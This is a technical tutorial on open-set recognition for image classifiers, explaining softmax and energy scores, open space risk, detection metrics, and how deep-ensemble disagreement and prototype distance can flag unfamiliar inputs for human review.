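# Open-set recognition with ensemble disagreement and prototype distance as triggers for human review

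## Why a classifier needs a way to say "none of these"

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. Developers build it by training a model, today usually a neural network, on examples whose class they know. After training, the classifier may receive inputs that belong to none of the classes on its list. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, give the example of a network that recognises certain types of skin lesion. In a clinic, it will also receive photographs of other skin conditions, and some that show no lesion at all. It will label each of them as a lesion from its list because it can give no other answer.

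Open-set recognition is the study of classifiers that can label an input "unknown" instead of assigning it to a trained class. A *known input* belongs to one of the trained classes, and an *unknown input* belongs to none of them. In a system with human reviewers, a person reviews any input labeled "unknown" before anyone acts on it.

### How softmax turns a weak match into a confident answer

The last layer of a classifying network computes one raw score per class, called a logit. A step called softmax then turns the logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$ into probabilities that sum to one:

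$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j}}$$

Suppose a network has two classes, cat and dog, and a clear photograph of a cat produces the logits 10 for "cat" and 5 for "dog". The probability of "cat" is then $e^{10}/(e^{10}+e^{5})$, or 0.993. A photograph of an airplane, which fits neither class well, produces 4 and −1, and the probability of "cat" is again 0.993. Softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, which is 5 in both cases, so the probability doesn't show that the airplane matched "cat" much more weakly than the cat did.

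Those numbers are invented, but real networks behave the same way. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as bird and truck. The network gave a CIFAR-10 image a top probability of 1.0 and a picture of a house number, from the SVHN dataset, a top probability of 0.99. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise.

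The logits can also be misleading. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a cat-dog classifier learns only the features that separate cats from dogs. It may confidently label an airplane with one of those features as a cat or a dog, even if the airplane barely resembles either animal, because training gave it no reason to learn which features airplanes lack.

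### Open-set recognition and open space risk

In 2013 Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues gave the problem its first formal definition in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, starting from geometry. A network or a camera pipeline turns each image into a list of numbers, or a point in some space, and the training examples occupy only small regions of that space. A linear classifier divides the whole space with a plane. It labels everything on one side "dog", even points very far from any photographed dog, so it also labels a raccoon "dog" if the raccoon's point falls on that side.

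They called the space far from known data *open space*, and the danger of handing out labels there *open space risk*. In words, it is the fraction of the territory labelled as a class that lies in open space. As a ratio, for one class of interest:

$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_{O} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $f(x)$ is 1 where the classifier assigns the class and 0 elsewhere, $O$ is the open space that receives the label, and $S_O$ is a large ball containing both $O$ and the training examples. As a one-dimensional example, suppose the dogs in the training set all fall between 0 and 10, the classifier labels everything above 0 as "dog", and the region under study ends at 100. Open space then makes up 90 of the 100 labelled units, so the risk is 0.9. If a second boundary ends the "dog" label at 12, the risk drops to 2/12, about 0.17. Scheirer and colleagues' method, the 1-vs-set machine,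 does roughly this by adding a second plane.

A classifier that rejected everything would run no risk in open space and would be useless. The full definition therefore asks for the function $f$ that minimises $R_O(f) + \lambda_r R_E(f)$, where $R_E$ is the error on the training data and $\lambda_r$ sets the balance between the two. They also proposed a measure of how open a problem is:

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times \text{training classes}}{\text{testing classes} + \text{target classes}}}$$

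A system that is trained on ten classes, must recognise all ten, and is shown fifty in use has an openness of 42%. If it is shown only the original ten, its openness is zero.

The ratio measures volume because nobody knows where in open space unknown inputs will appear, and Scheirer and colleagues say that other definitions are possible. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of detection methods, replaces volume with probability, defining the risk as the share of accepted probability mass that comes from unknown inputs. This is closer to what an operator cares about, but it requires the distribution of unknown inputs, which no operator has in advance.

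Bendale and Boult (2016), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, extended the idea to deep networks with OpenMax, which estimates an explicit probability for "unknown", and they proved that its open space risk is bounded. But Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, co-written by Boult and Scheirer, judge that OpenMax did little better in experiments than a good ordinary classifier. The bound applies to inputs far from the known classes, so it doesn't help with a raccoon that lands close to the dogs.

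### Neighbouring problems with similar names

Several research communities work on versions of this problem. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Yang, Zhou and colleagues bring five of them into one framework and date the most common name, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, to 2017. Anomaly detection looks for departures from what is normal, often without distinguishing between classes. A defect on a factory part is the typical case, but Li and colleagues note that an anomaly can also be a rare but genuine member of a known class. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes novelty detection as open-set recognition with a single known class. Outlier detection searches a complete dataset for its odd members, whereas a deployed classifier has to judge inputs as they arrive.

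OOD detection and open-set recognition are the hardest pair to separate. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, say the main difference is in the test data. Open-set papers usually split the classes of one dataset into known and unknown, while OOD papers took their unknowns from other datasets. Miyai and colleagues consider that boundary to have "effectively disappeared". Rabinowitz and colleagues still distinguish the two because OOD detection only decides whether to accept an input, while an open-set system must also assign the right class to what it accepts. This distinction matters for anyone running a review queue, since an accepted input with the wrong label is still an error. Scores developed in either field are freely used in the other.

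### A new class, or a known class that looks different

Inputs can change after deployment in two ways that a detector easily confuses. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines both formally. Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of the inputs, $P(X)$, changes while the relation between input and label, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. The paper's example is a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, when all the dogs in the training images sat on grass. Under *semantic shift*, the relation changes because new classes appear, as when a cat-dog classifier is given an image of a fox.

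The dog in the raincoat is a known input, and so is a scan of a familiar disease from a new machine in another hospital. A detector that reacts to the machine instead of the disease may send nearly everything from that hospital to the reviewers. A person might still want to see the first scans from a new machine, because the classifier's accuracy on them is uncertain, but those reviews serve a different purpose from finding new diseases and should be counted separately.

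Researchers have not solved the problem of telling the two shifts apart, which *SmoothOperator* (2026) calls the fundamental challenge of open-set recognition. *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) deals with streams in which restyled known classes and new classes arrive together. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and resampled images of known classes to the known-class test data, this posed a significant challenge for all the approaches they examined.

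Unknown inputs also differ in how much they resemble the known ones. *Near unknowns* closely resemble a trained class, and *far unknowns* do not. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues count photographs of other objects, such as bottles and apples, as near, and digits, textures and scenery as far. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, separated the two by type of shift. Near unknowns differ from the training data only in class, while far unknowns also differ in visual style. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the later version sorted the test sets by how well existing detectors did on them instead of by similarity in meaning. "Near" there partly means "hard for current methods", so detectors can be expected to score worse on the near sets.

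### Why uncertain and unknown are different things

Boult and colleagues argued in a 2019 survey, *Learning and the Unknown*, that sending a person every input on which the classifier is unsure is not sufficient, because an unknown input need not look uncertain. In the two-class network, a blurred photograph of a small dog might produce the logits 6 for cat and 5.9 for dog, which softmax turns into 52% and 48%. The network is uncertain even though the input belongs to a known class. The airplane belongs to neither class, yet it gets a top probability of 99.3%. A rule that flags inputs with a low top probability would therefore send the blurred dog for review and let the airplane through.

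The same survey also finds a background or "garbage" class insufficient. Such a class needs examples of everything else, and Scheirer and colleagues had already observed that nobody can model the variety of negatives well, because the raccoon, the owl and the airplane have nothing in common except that they are not dogs.

Li and colleagues make the strongest version of this argument. They hold that a classifier trained only on known classes learns which label fits an input best, that no adjustment can make it determine whether the input belongs to any of those classes, and that the whole approach is therefore misspecified. This seems right about what the scores can guarantee, but it is too strong as a prediction of how often they fail, because in practice how well the best label fits is correlated with whether the input belongs to a known class. In the experiment with random noise, where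 the average confidence was 91%, a random real digit still received a higher top probability than a random noise image 90% of the time. Li and colleagues themselves describe the top probability as highly competitive with newer methods. A reviewer can use a score that is only correlated with novelty, provided someone has measured how often it is wrong.

### From the input to the reviewer

The network converts each input into an *embedding*, the vector of features from which its last layer computes the logits. A separate calculation produces a *novelty score*, a single number that is higher when the input looks less familiar. The score may measure how much several separately trained networks disagree about the input, or how far the embedding lies from a typical example of each class. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system *flags* the input and adds it to a queue. A reviewer then decides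 whether it belongs to a known class, is something new, or is perhaps a spoiled image. The system can use that answer to adjust the threshold or retrain the detector.

If an unknown input scores below the review threshold, no reviewer sees it, so it is also missing from the feedback.

### False alarms, misses and the words for them

The flagging step can fail in two ways. A *false alarm* is a known input that the system flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of known inputs it flags. A *miss* is an unknown input that the system does not flag, and the miss rate is the share of unknown inputs it does not flag. Raising the threshold lowers the false alarm rate and raises the miss rate.

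Nearly every paper reports the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a random unknown input has a higher novelty score than a random known one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many papers also report an error rate at one fixed setting, commonly the *miss rate at 5% false alarms*, which is the fraction of unknown inputs that the detector fails to flag when its threshold is set to flag 5% of known ones.

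The miss rate at a fixed threshold often reveals failures that are not apparent from the AUROC. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, a refinement of the top-probability score, on a CIFAR-10 network with a single threshold set at 5% false alarms. It missed 4% of the images from Tiny ImageNet, 11% of those from a scene collection called LSUN, and 51% of the house numbers in SVHN. Yet its AUROC for the house numbers was 0.90, which seems respectable. House numbers are usually classified as far unknowns, so far unknowns are not always easy to detect. A second method, SNGP, missed only 5% of the house numbers.

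Neither measure accounts for the *base rate*, the share of all incoming inputs that are unknown. *What Information Matters?* (2026) warns that AUROC can look too optimistic when unknown inputs are rare. Researchers usually supplement it with the AUPR, the area under a curve that plots precision (here, the share of flagged inputs that are unknown) against the share of unknown inputs caught. When Hendrycks and Gimpel tried to pick out words from tweets with a model trained on newspaper text, the AUROC was 0.80 and the AUPR was 0.41, compared with an AUPR of 0.08 for random flagging. Because the AUPR depends on the base rate, AUPR figures from test sets with different base rates are not comparable. Some papers also give a detection error, which *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) defines as the lowest achievable error when known and unknown inputs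 are equally common, though in practice they seldom are.

A "false positive" can be a false alarm or a miss, depending on which group a paper calls positive. Liu and colleagues and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* call the known inputs positive, so their "FPR95", the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is a miss rate. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), Zhang and colleagues, and *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) call the unknown or anomalous inputs positive, so the same abbreviation means a false alarm rate. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) reports "TPR5", the share of unknowns caught at 5% false alarms, which is one minus the miss rate at that setting.

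| Quantity | Name if known inputs are positive | Name if unknown inputs are positive |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | False negative rate | False positive rate |
| Miss rate | False positive rate | False negative rate |
| Miss rate at 5% false alarms | FPR95 | 1 − TPR5 |
| False alarm rate at 5% misses | 1 − TPR at 5% FPR | FPR95 |

*Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found papers that cite one another but switch between the two versions without explanation, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found some that never state which they use. AUROC doesn't have this problem, because it stays the same if you swap the groups and reverse the sign of the score. From here on, all error rates appear as false alarms and misses, whatever the original paper called them.

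### Two baselines: softmax and energy

Two scores require almost no extra computation, because they use only the logits that any trained classifier already computes. Ensembles and prototypes are worth the extra work only if they outperform these scores.

The older one is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. Turned round so that higher means less familiar, it is

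$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k(x)$$

The other is the energy score of Liu and colleagues:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)/T}$$

$T$ is a scaling constant, here 1. The sum is the denominator of softmax, so energy retains the overall size of the logits, the very thing softmax discards. For the cat with logits 10 and 5 the energy is −10.007, and for the airplane with 4 and −1 it is −4.007. The airplane has the higher energy and looks less familiar, as it should. A short identity shows where the softmax score loses this difference:

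$$\log \max_k p_k(x) = E(x) + \max_k f_k(x)$$

Adding the largest logit back to the energy gives −0.007 in both cases. The real pair of images, with top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, had energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

Energy reduced the miss rate at 5% false alarms from 51% to 33% with a CIFAR-10 network, averaged over six sets of unknown images. Average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on two of the six sets, textures and house numbers. The results of broader tests by Zhang and colleagues were similarly mixed. The table gives their AUROC for each baseline, by the dataset that supplied the known classes.

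| Known classes | Softmax, near | Energy, near | Softmax, far | Energy, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.880 | 0.876 | 0.907 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.803 | 0.809 | 0.778 | 0.798 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 0.833 | 0.825 | 0.901 | 0.909 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.760 | 0.759 | 0.852 | 0.895 |

Energy is ahead on far unknowns in all four rows and slightly behind on near unknowns in three, though several of the gaps are no larger than the variation between training runs. One likely reason it falls behind on near unknowns is that the largest logit dominates the energy, and a near unknown can also produce a large logit. In an example from Rabinowitz and colleagues, images of one ImageNet class had an average top logit of 8.96, and the unknown images that the network most confidently assigned to that class averaged 8.14. With a thousand known classes, both baselines give a near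 unknown a lower novelty score than a known input about one time in four.

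## Disagreement within an ensemble as a sign of an unknown input

The softmax and energy scores use the logits of a single network. The same training data could have produced many other networks, and one that is just as accurate on cats and dogs might give the airplane a different label. A developer can train several networks and compare their answers to see which predictions the data determined and which depended on chance. If the networks disagree, the input may be unlike the training examples.

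### Building a deep ensemble

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced the *deep ensemble* in 2017. Developers train the same architecture several times on the same data, changing only the random initial weights and the random order of the training examples. The resulting networks, usually five or ten, are the *members* of the ensemble. Each member computes class probabilities for a new input, and the system averages them to choose a label.

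The ensemble's members should agree on known inputs, because training pushed all of them toward the same labels, but nothing in training made them agree on other inputs. Suppose one member learned to tell cats from dogs by their ears and another by their snouts, and both features work on cats and dogs. An airplane has neither ears nor a snout, so the two members may predict different classes based on accidental resemblances.

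The members of an ensemble may assign an unknown input to the same class. They share their data and architecture and are trained only to label known inputs correctly, so nothing guarantees that they will disagree on unknown ones.

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, trained ensembles on randomly reweighted copies of a training set to separate disagreement caused by random training choices from disagreement caused by slightly different data. On CIFAR-10, ImageNet, skin lesions and news articles, the reweighting contributed only 0.21 to 0.55 times as much disagreement as the random choices. A deep ensemble varies only the random choices, so it captures most but not all of the disagreement.

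Jain and Bates also proved that disagreement on a given input shrinks in proportion to the number of training examples, under assumptions that they call unrealistic for deep networks. One of these assumptions is that the correct label is on the classifier's list. This is false for an unknown input, so we need experiments to find out whether unknown inputs produce more disagreement than known ones.

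### Variance and mutual information

Write $p_k^{(m)}$ for the probability that member $m$ gives to class $k$, and $\bar p_k$ for the average over all $M$ members. The variance of a class probability is

$$v_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(p_k^{(m)} - \bar p_k\right)^2$$

Adding up the variances of all classes gives one novelty score for the input.

The more common score, mutual information, builds on entropy. The entropy of a prediction, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. With two classes and natural logarithms, the maximum is 0.693. Mutual information is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members:

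$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\!\left(p^{(m)}\right)$$

An ensemble's averaged prediction can be uncertain because each member's prediction is uncertain, or because the members confidently predict different classes. Subtracting the average entropy of the members' predictions from the entropy of the averaged prediction measures their disagreement. For $M$ members, this difference can't exceed $\log M$, which is 1.61 for five members.

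Here are three cases with four members and two classes, cat and dog.

| Case | Probability of "cat" from each member | Variance | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All undecided | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 − 0.693 = 0 |
| Confident and split | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.693 − 0 = 0.693 |
| Confidently wrong together | 0.99, 0.99, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.00003 | 0.078 − 0.077 = 0.001 |

A blurred photograph of a small dog might leave every member uncertain in the same way. Because the dog is a known input, both disagreement scores are right not to flag it, whereas a low top probability would have done so. An airplane is an unknown input, and the method relies on the members disagreeing about its class. If all four members classify it as a cat, however, both scores are close to zero and the system misses it. Adding more members of the same kind won't help if they make the same mistake.

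The two scores usually rank inputs similarly, but they treat unlikely classes differently. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, show that

$$I \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \frac{v_k}{\bar p_k}$$

so the same variance counts for more when the class has a low average probability. Suppose two members give one class 0.51 and 0.49, and another class 0.02 and 0. The variance is 0.0001 for both classes. In the approximation, the first pair adds 0.0001 to the mutual information and the second adds 0.005, fifty times as much. Variance nearly ignores such a class because it can never exceed $\bar p_k(1-\bar p_k)$. For a class with an average probability of 0.01, that limit is about 0.01, however strongly the members disagree.

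### Five networks on ImageNet

Early work mostly demonstrated the idea on toy data with few dimensions. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested it on photographs. They trained five copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on 200 ImageNet classes and then gave them nine collections of unknown images, including similar ImageNet classes from outside the 200, species photographs from iNaturalist, textures, colonoscopy frames and random noise. The table gives averages over all nine.

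| Score | Networks | Miss rate at 5% false alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 1 | 66.6% | 0.845 |
| Entropy | 1 | 62.1% | 0.860 |
| Energy | 1 | 47.7% | 0.886 |
| Top probability of the averaged prediction | 5 | 63.5% | 0.867 |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 5 | 58.0% | 0.882 |
| Average entropy of the members | 5 | 57.5% | 0.881 |
| Mutual information | 5 | 78.8% | 0.835 |
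| Average energy of the members | 5 | 43.4% | 0.902 |

Mutual information performed worst. Although it requires five networks, it missed more unknown images than the top probability from a single network did. On iNaturalist, it missed 90% of unknown images, compared with 59% for single-network entropy.

The reason, according to Xia and Bouganis, is that every member tended to have low confidence on unknown images. Members can disagree strongly only if they are confident, so low confidence limits mutual information. Suppose two members give an unknown image probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for "cat". Their top labels differ, but their mutual information is only 0.02. If they give an awkward photograph of a real cat 0.95 and 0.55, their top labels match, yet their mutual information is 0.12, six times as high. Average entropy is correctly higher for the unknown image (0.67) than for the cat (0.44).

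Known and unknown images with the same average entropy had much the same disagreement, measured by mutual information, though textures were a partial exception. That explains why the entropy of the averaged prediction, which adds disagreement to the average entropy, did no better overall than the average entropy alone.

Ensembles still beat single networks when both used the same score. Xia and Bouganis explain this by viewing each member as a separate detector that makes its own mistakes about which inputs are unknown. Averaging the detectors' scores cancels some of those mistakes, so the explanation does not rely on disagreement as a signal. Their mathematical argument treats each score as a probability that the input is unknown. By Jensen's inequality, the log loss of the averaged probability is never higher than the average of the members' log losses. The argument does not depend on entropy,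 so they tried averaging energy instead and got the best result in the table.

Adding four networks lowered the miss rate only modestly, though, from 47.7% to 43.4% with energy as the score. Replacing entropy with energy in a single network had already lowered it from 62.1% to 47.7%, with almost no extra computation. On the similar ImageNet classes, every score had a miss rate between 80% and 84%.

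Mutual information did best on one collection, ImageNet-O. Its creators picked unknown images that a trained ResNet labels with high confidence, which puts scores based on a single network's uncertainty at a disadvantage. Xia and Bouganis suspect that the ensemble members were each confident on these images and so could disagree with one another. They point to a similar effect in machine translation, where disagreement exposed models that copied an unfamiliar input with high confidence instead of translating it. Disagreement can therefore catch some of the unknown inputs that a confidence score is most likely to miss, but it isn't a good score to use alone on ordinary photographs.

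### Which measure of disagreement separates best

If a system uses disagreement, mutual information is usually a better choice than variance. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) compares three measures on an ensemble of five networks trained on CIFAR-10: mutual information, variance, and a measure that responds only when members prefer different labels. The table gives the AUROC for three sources of unknown images.

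| Unknown images | Mutual information | Variance | Label disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (other objects) | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.758 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |

Label disagreement did much worse because it counts only the members' votes and ignores their probabilities. It is zero whenever every member ranks the same class first, even if one gives that class a probability of 99% and another 40%.

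The gap between mutual information and variance is small here, but it can be much larger when there are more classes. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier took a network trained on ImageNet and obtained several predictions per image by randomly switching off parts of it. On images of house numbers, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.969, while variance had only 0.580, not far above chance. A plausible cause is the limit on variance for unlikely classes, since nearly all classes are unlikely when a network spreads its probability over a thousand of them.

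These results don't contradict the earlier ImageNet test, because they compare only measures of disagreement and include neither single-network scores nor the energy score. The paper also warns that the ranking depends on which unknown inputs the experimenter chooses, and cites Li and colleagues' objection that such tests may be designed to answer the wrong question.

Toure and Stephens tested their approximation, $\frac{1}{2}\sum_k v_k/\bar p_k$, as a standalone score. With clothing images as known inputs and Japanese characters as unknown ones, it had an AUROC of 0.735, compared with 0.724 for mutual information and 0.710 for variance. These figures come from a Bayesian network, which learns a distribution over its weights and draws a new set for each prediction. With a deep ensemble on hospital records, the three measures were nearly equal, at 0.753, 0.752 and 0.750.

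In the hospital test, the classifier predicted whether a patient would die, with intensive-care patients as known inputs and newborns as unknown ones. Both labels still apply to newborns, so they are closer to a known class that looks different than to a new class. The choice of model affected the results far more than the choice of measure did. On the same records, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.802 with the Bayesian network and 0.752 with the ensemble.

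The approximation splits the score by class, so a reviewer could see which labels the members disagree about. The total score works better for detection than the score for any single class. In the clothing test, the total had an AUROC of 0.735, while the individual classes had AUROCs between 0.537 and 0.683.

### The *probly* benchmark

Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods in *probly*, using a software package of the same name. Their ensembles had ten members. The known classes came from CIFAR-10 or were all thousand ImageNet classes, and each AUROC is an average over three runs.

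| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| Deep ensemble, mutual information | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Deep ensemble, interval score | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
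| Dropout at test time | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.751 | 0.761 | 0.875 | 0.905 |
| Ten output layers on one shared network | 0.681 | 0.733 | 0.502 | 0.498 |

Mutual information from ten networks beat the single network in all four columns. For ImageNet, the gain was 0.041 on far unknowns but only 0.006 on near unknowns, a small improvement for nine extra networks. On near unknowns, a single network did better than the ensemble after temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant chosen on held-out known data.

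The interval score in the fourth row uses the same ten trained networks, so any improvement requires no extra training. For each class, the lowest and highest probabilities given by any member set the limits. The score is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy among all predictions within those limits. If nine of ten members give "cat" a probability of 1 and the tenth gives "dog" a probability of 1, mutual information is 0.325, but the interval score is 0.693, the same as for an even split. One member whose confident prediction differs from the rest is enough to produce a high score. This may be why the interval score did better in all four columns, although the benchmark doesn't test that explanation.

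Xia and Bouganis found that mutual information did worse than a single network on ImageNet, but in this benchmark it did better. The two experiments differ in their known classes, number of members, training method and test images, and nobody has worked out which of these differences matters. The benchmark doesn't include energy, so it doesn't test Xia and Bouganis's more useful finding, that averaged energy beats mutual information. Zhang and colleagues tested different networks, so the comparison is rough, but a single network's energy score had an AUROC of 0.895 on far unknowns for ImageNet in their tests, well above anything in this table.

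### Training members to disagree

The members of an ordinary ensemble differ only by chance. Several methods deliberately train members to differ, which works only if they still agree on known inputs, because an ensemble that disagreed on every input would flag all the known ones as unknown.

*Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang, 2022) uses a batch of unlabelled inputs to train an ensemble that detects unknown ones. Its example is a hospital that collects a week of X-rays, some of which may show a new disease. The method, ERD, copies a trained classifier several times. For each copy, it labels the entire batch with a different known class, then briefly trains the copy on the original training data and the labelled batch together.

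Suppose one copy has to learn that everything in the batch is a truck. A known image of a bird resembles thousands of training images with the label "bird", so the copy is slow to learn the wrong label. An unknown image has no such relatives, so the copy learns "truck" quickly. Training stops when accuracy on held-out known images is at its highest, before the wrong labels for known images sink in. At that point each copy labels the birds correctly and gives the unknown images its own arbitrary label. The novelty score is the average distance between the copies' predictions:

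$$s_{\text{ERD}}(x) = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{1}{2}\sum_{c}\left|p_c^{(i)}(x)-p_c^{(j)}(x)\right|$$

where $K$ is the number of copies and $c$ runs over the classes. Țifrea and colleagues proved that a suitable stopping time exists for a two-layer network and data that form well-separated clusters. For larger networks they rely on experiments.

ERD's gains were largest where ordinary ensembles performed poorly. With half of the CIFAR-10 classes known and the other half unknown, the AUROC rose from 0.80 for an ordinary ensemble to 0.89 for ERD. At the threshold that caught 95% of the unknown images, the ordinary ensemble also flagged 61% of the known ones, while ERD flagged 43%. The same split of CIFAR-100 gave a smaller improvement, from 0.78 to 0.81. A simpler method, which trains one classifier to tell the same batch apart from the training data, had an AUROC of 0.85 on CIFAR-10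 and only 0.66 on CIFAR-100, so the disagreement does contribute to ERD's performance.

ERD can learn only from unknown inputs that have already arrived. In these experiments, half of the images in the unlabelled batch came from unknown classes, and the test images included the same unknown classes in the same proportion. Țifrea and colleagues report that the method still works when the batch has considerably fewer unknown images than images of any one known class. Even so, it is much better suited to a weekly search for a spreading disease than to a decision about the first patient with that disease.

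Another method, Agree to Disagree, trains all members to label the training data correctly and adds a penalty when two of them agree on separate, unlabelled unknown examples. If $a$ and $b$ are the probabilities that two members give to the class that one of them prefers, the penalty is

$$-\log\big(a(1-b) + b(1-a)\big)$$

The penalty is 1.71 when both members give the class a probability of 0.9, but only 0.20 when one gives it 0.9 and the other 0.1. The method requires unknown examples during training, and comparing every pair of members takes a lot of computation as the ensemble grows.

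*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) removed the need for unknown examples by applying the same penalty to hard examples in the ordinary training set. The method weights each example by the ensemble's loss on it, divided by the square of the average loss in the current batch. An example with twice the average loss gets a weight of 1 early in training, when the average is 2, and a weight of 4 later, when the average has fallen to 0.5. The pressure to disagree therefore stays low until the members have learned most of the task. The method also compares only one random pair of members at each step, which keeps the computation manageable for ImageNet.

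Diversified members disagreed far more on unknown images. Five ordinary members gave an average of 1.23 different labels to an unknown image from OpenImages, while five diversified members gave 4.11. The diversified members gave an average of 1.36 on known validation images. Rubinstein and colleagues' novelty score takes the highest probability that any member gives each class and sums these over all classes, so one member that confidently disagrees raises it, as with the interval score. They report that it outperformed many existing detectors.

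Those figures describe the version that best detected unknown classes in the test collections, but an operator can't choose a version that way before the unknown inputs arrive. The version that best detected corrupted photographs gave five different labels to almost every image, including known ones. Its members' votes therefore couldn't distinguish known images from unknown ones, though it could still rank images by finer differences in the predicted probabilities.

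More diversity among ensemble members doesn't always improve detection. The *probly* benchmark includes DARE, which trains members to have the largest weights that still fit the training data. This is meant to make their predictions diverge on unfamiliar inputs. For CIFAR-10, Hofman, Damke and colleagues measured AUROCs for DARE of 0.879 on near unknowns and 0.914 on far unknowns. An ordinary deep ensemble of the same size scored 0.901 and 0.928.

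### What several networks cost, and cheaper substitutes

An ensemble of ten networks needs roughly ten times as much computation as one network, both to train and to classify each input. In the *probly* experiments, training took about 3 hours for a single network and 25 for an ensemble on ImageNet, and half an hour and 5 hours on CIFAR-10. For a hospital that classifies a few hundred scans a day, running the ensemble probably costs very little compared with a reviewer's time. The extra computation matters more for a camera that has to classify every frame as it arrives.

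Averaging the members' predictions also reduces errors on known images. In the experiment by Xia and Bouganis, the averaged prediction was wrong on 16.3% of them, against 19.0% for the average member. The ensemble's extra computation therefore also leads to fewer wrong labels among the inputs that nobody reviews.

The substitutes in the benchmark table that need less training mostly lost the advantage of an ensemble. Dropout at test time uses one trained network and randomly switches off some of its units on each pass, so repeated passes give different predictions. It saves training time, but Hofman, Damke and colleagues used 100 passes per input, ten times as many as their deep ensemble needed. It performed about as well as a single network on ImageNet and worse on CIFAR-10.

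BatchEnsemble shares one set of weights and gives each member only a small rescaling of them. It performed about as well as the single network on CIFAR-10 and worse on ImageNet. The design that needs the least compute trains ten output layers on top of one shared network, and on CIFAR-10 it was no better than chance. A likely reason is that all ten layers receive identical features and solve the same simple fitting problem, so they end up nearly identical. None of them can use information about an airplane that is missing from the shared features.

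The Laplace approximation did better. It estimates how far a trained network's weights can change before the network fits the data much worse, and draws several sets of weights from that range. On ImageNet it matched the deep ensemble, at 0.785 and 0.821. On CIFAR-10 it fell slightly below the single network, so an operator would have to test it on their own data before relying on it.

### When cross-validation folds pass for an ensemble

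Many teams have several networks left over from cross-validation. In five-fold cross-validation, a developer estimates accuracy on unseen data by dividing the training data into five parts and training five networks, each without one of the parts. Reusing these networks to measure disagreement requires no extra training, but they aren't a deep ensemble, because each one has learned from different data.

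*Lost in the Folds* (Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 studies of uncertainty in medical image segmentation (outlining organs or lesions in a scan). Ten used cross-validation folds, and seven of those called the result a deep ensemble.

For a detector of unknown inputs, the difference matters most with rare classes. If most examples of a rare disease fall into one part of the data, the network trained without that part will have learned from very few of them. It may disagree with the other four on every new case of the disease, and the system will then flag a known disease as unknown. The reviewer may well want to see those cases, but each one counts as a false alarm.

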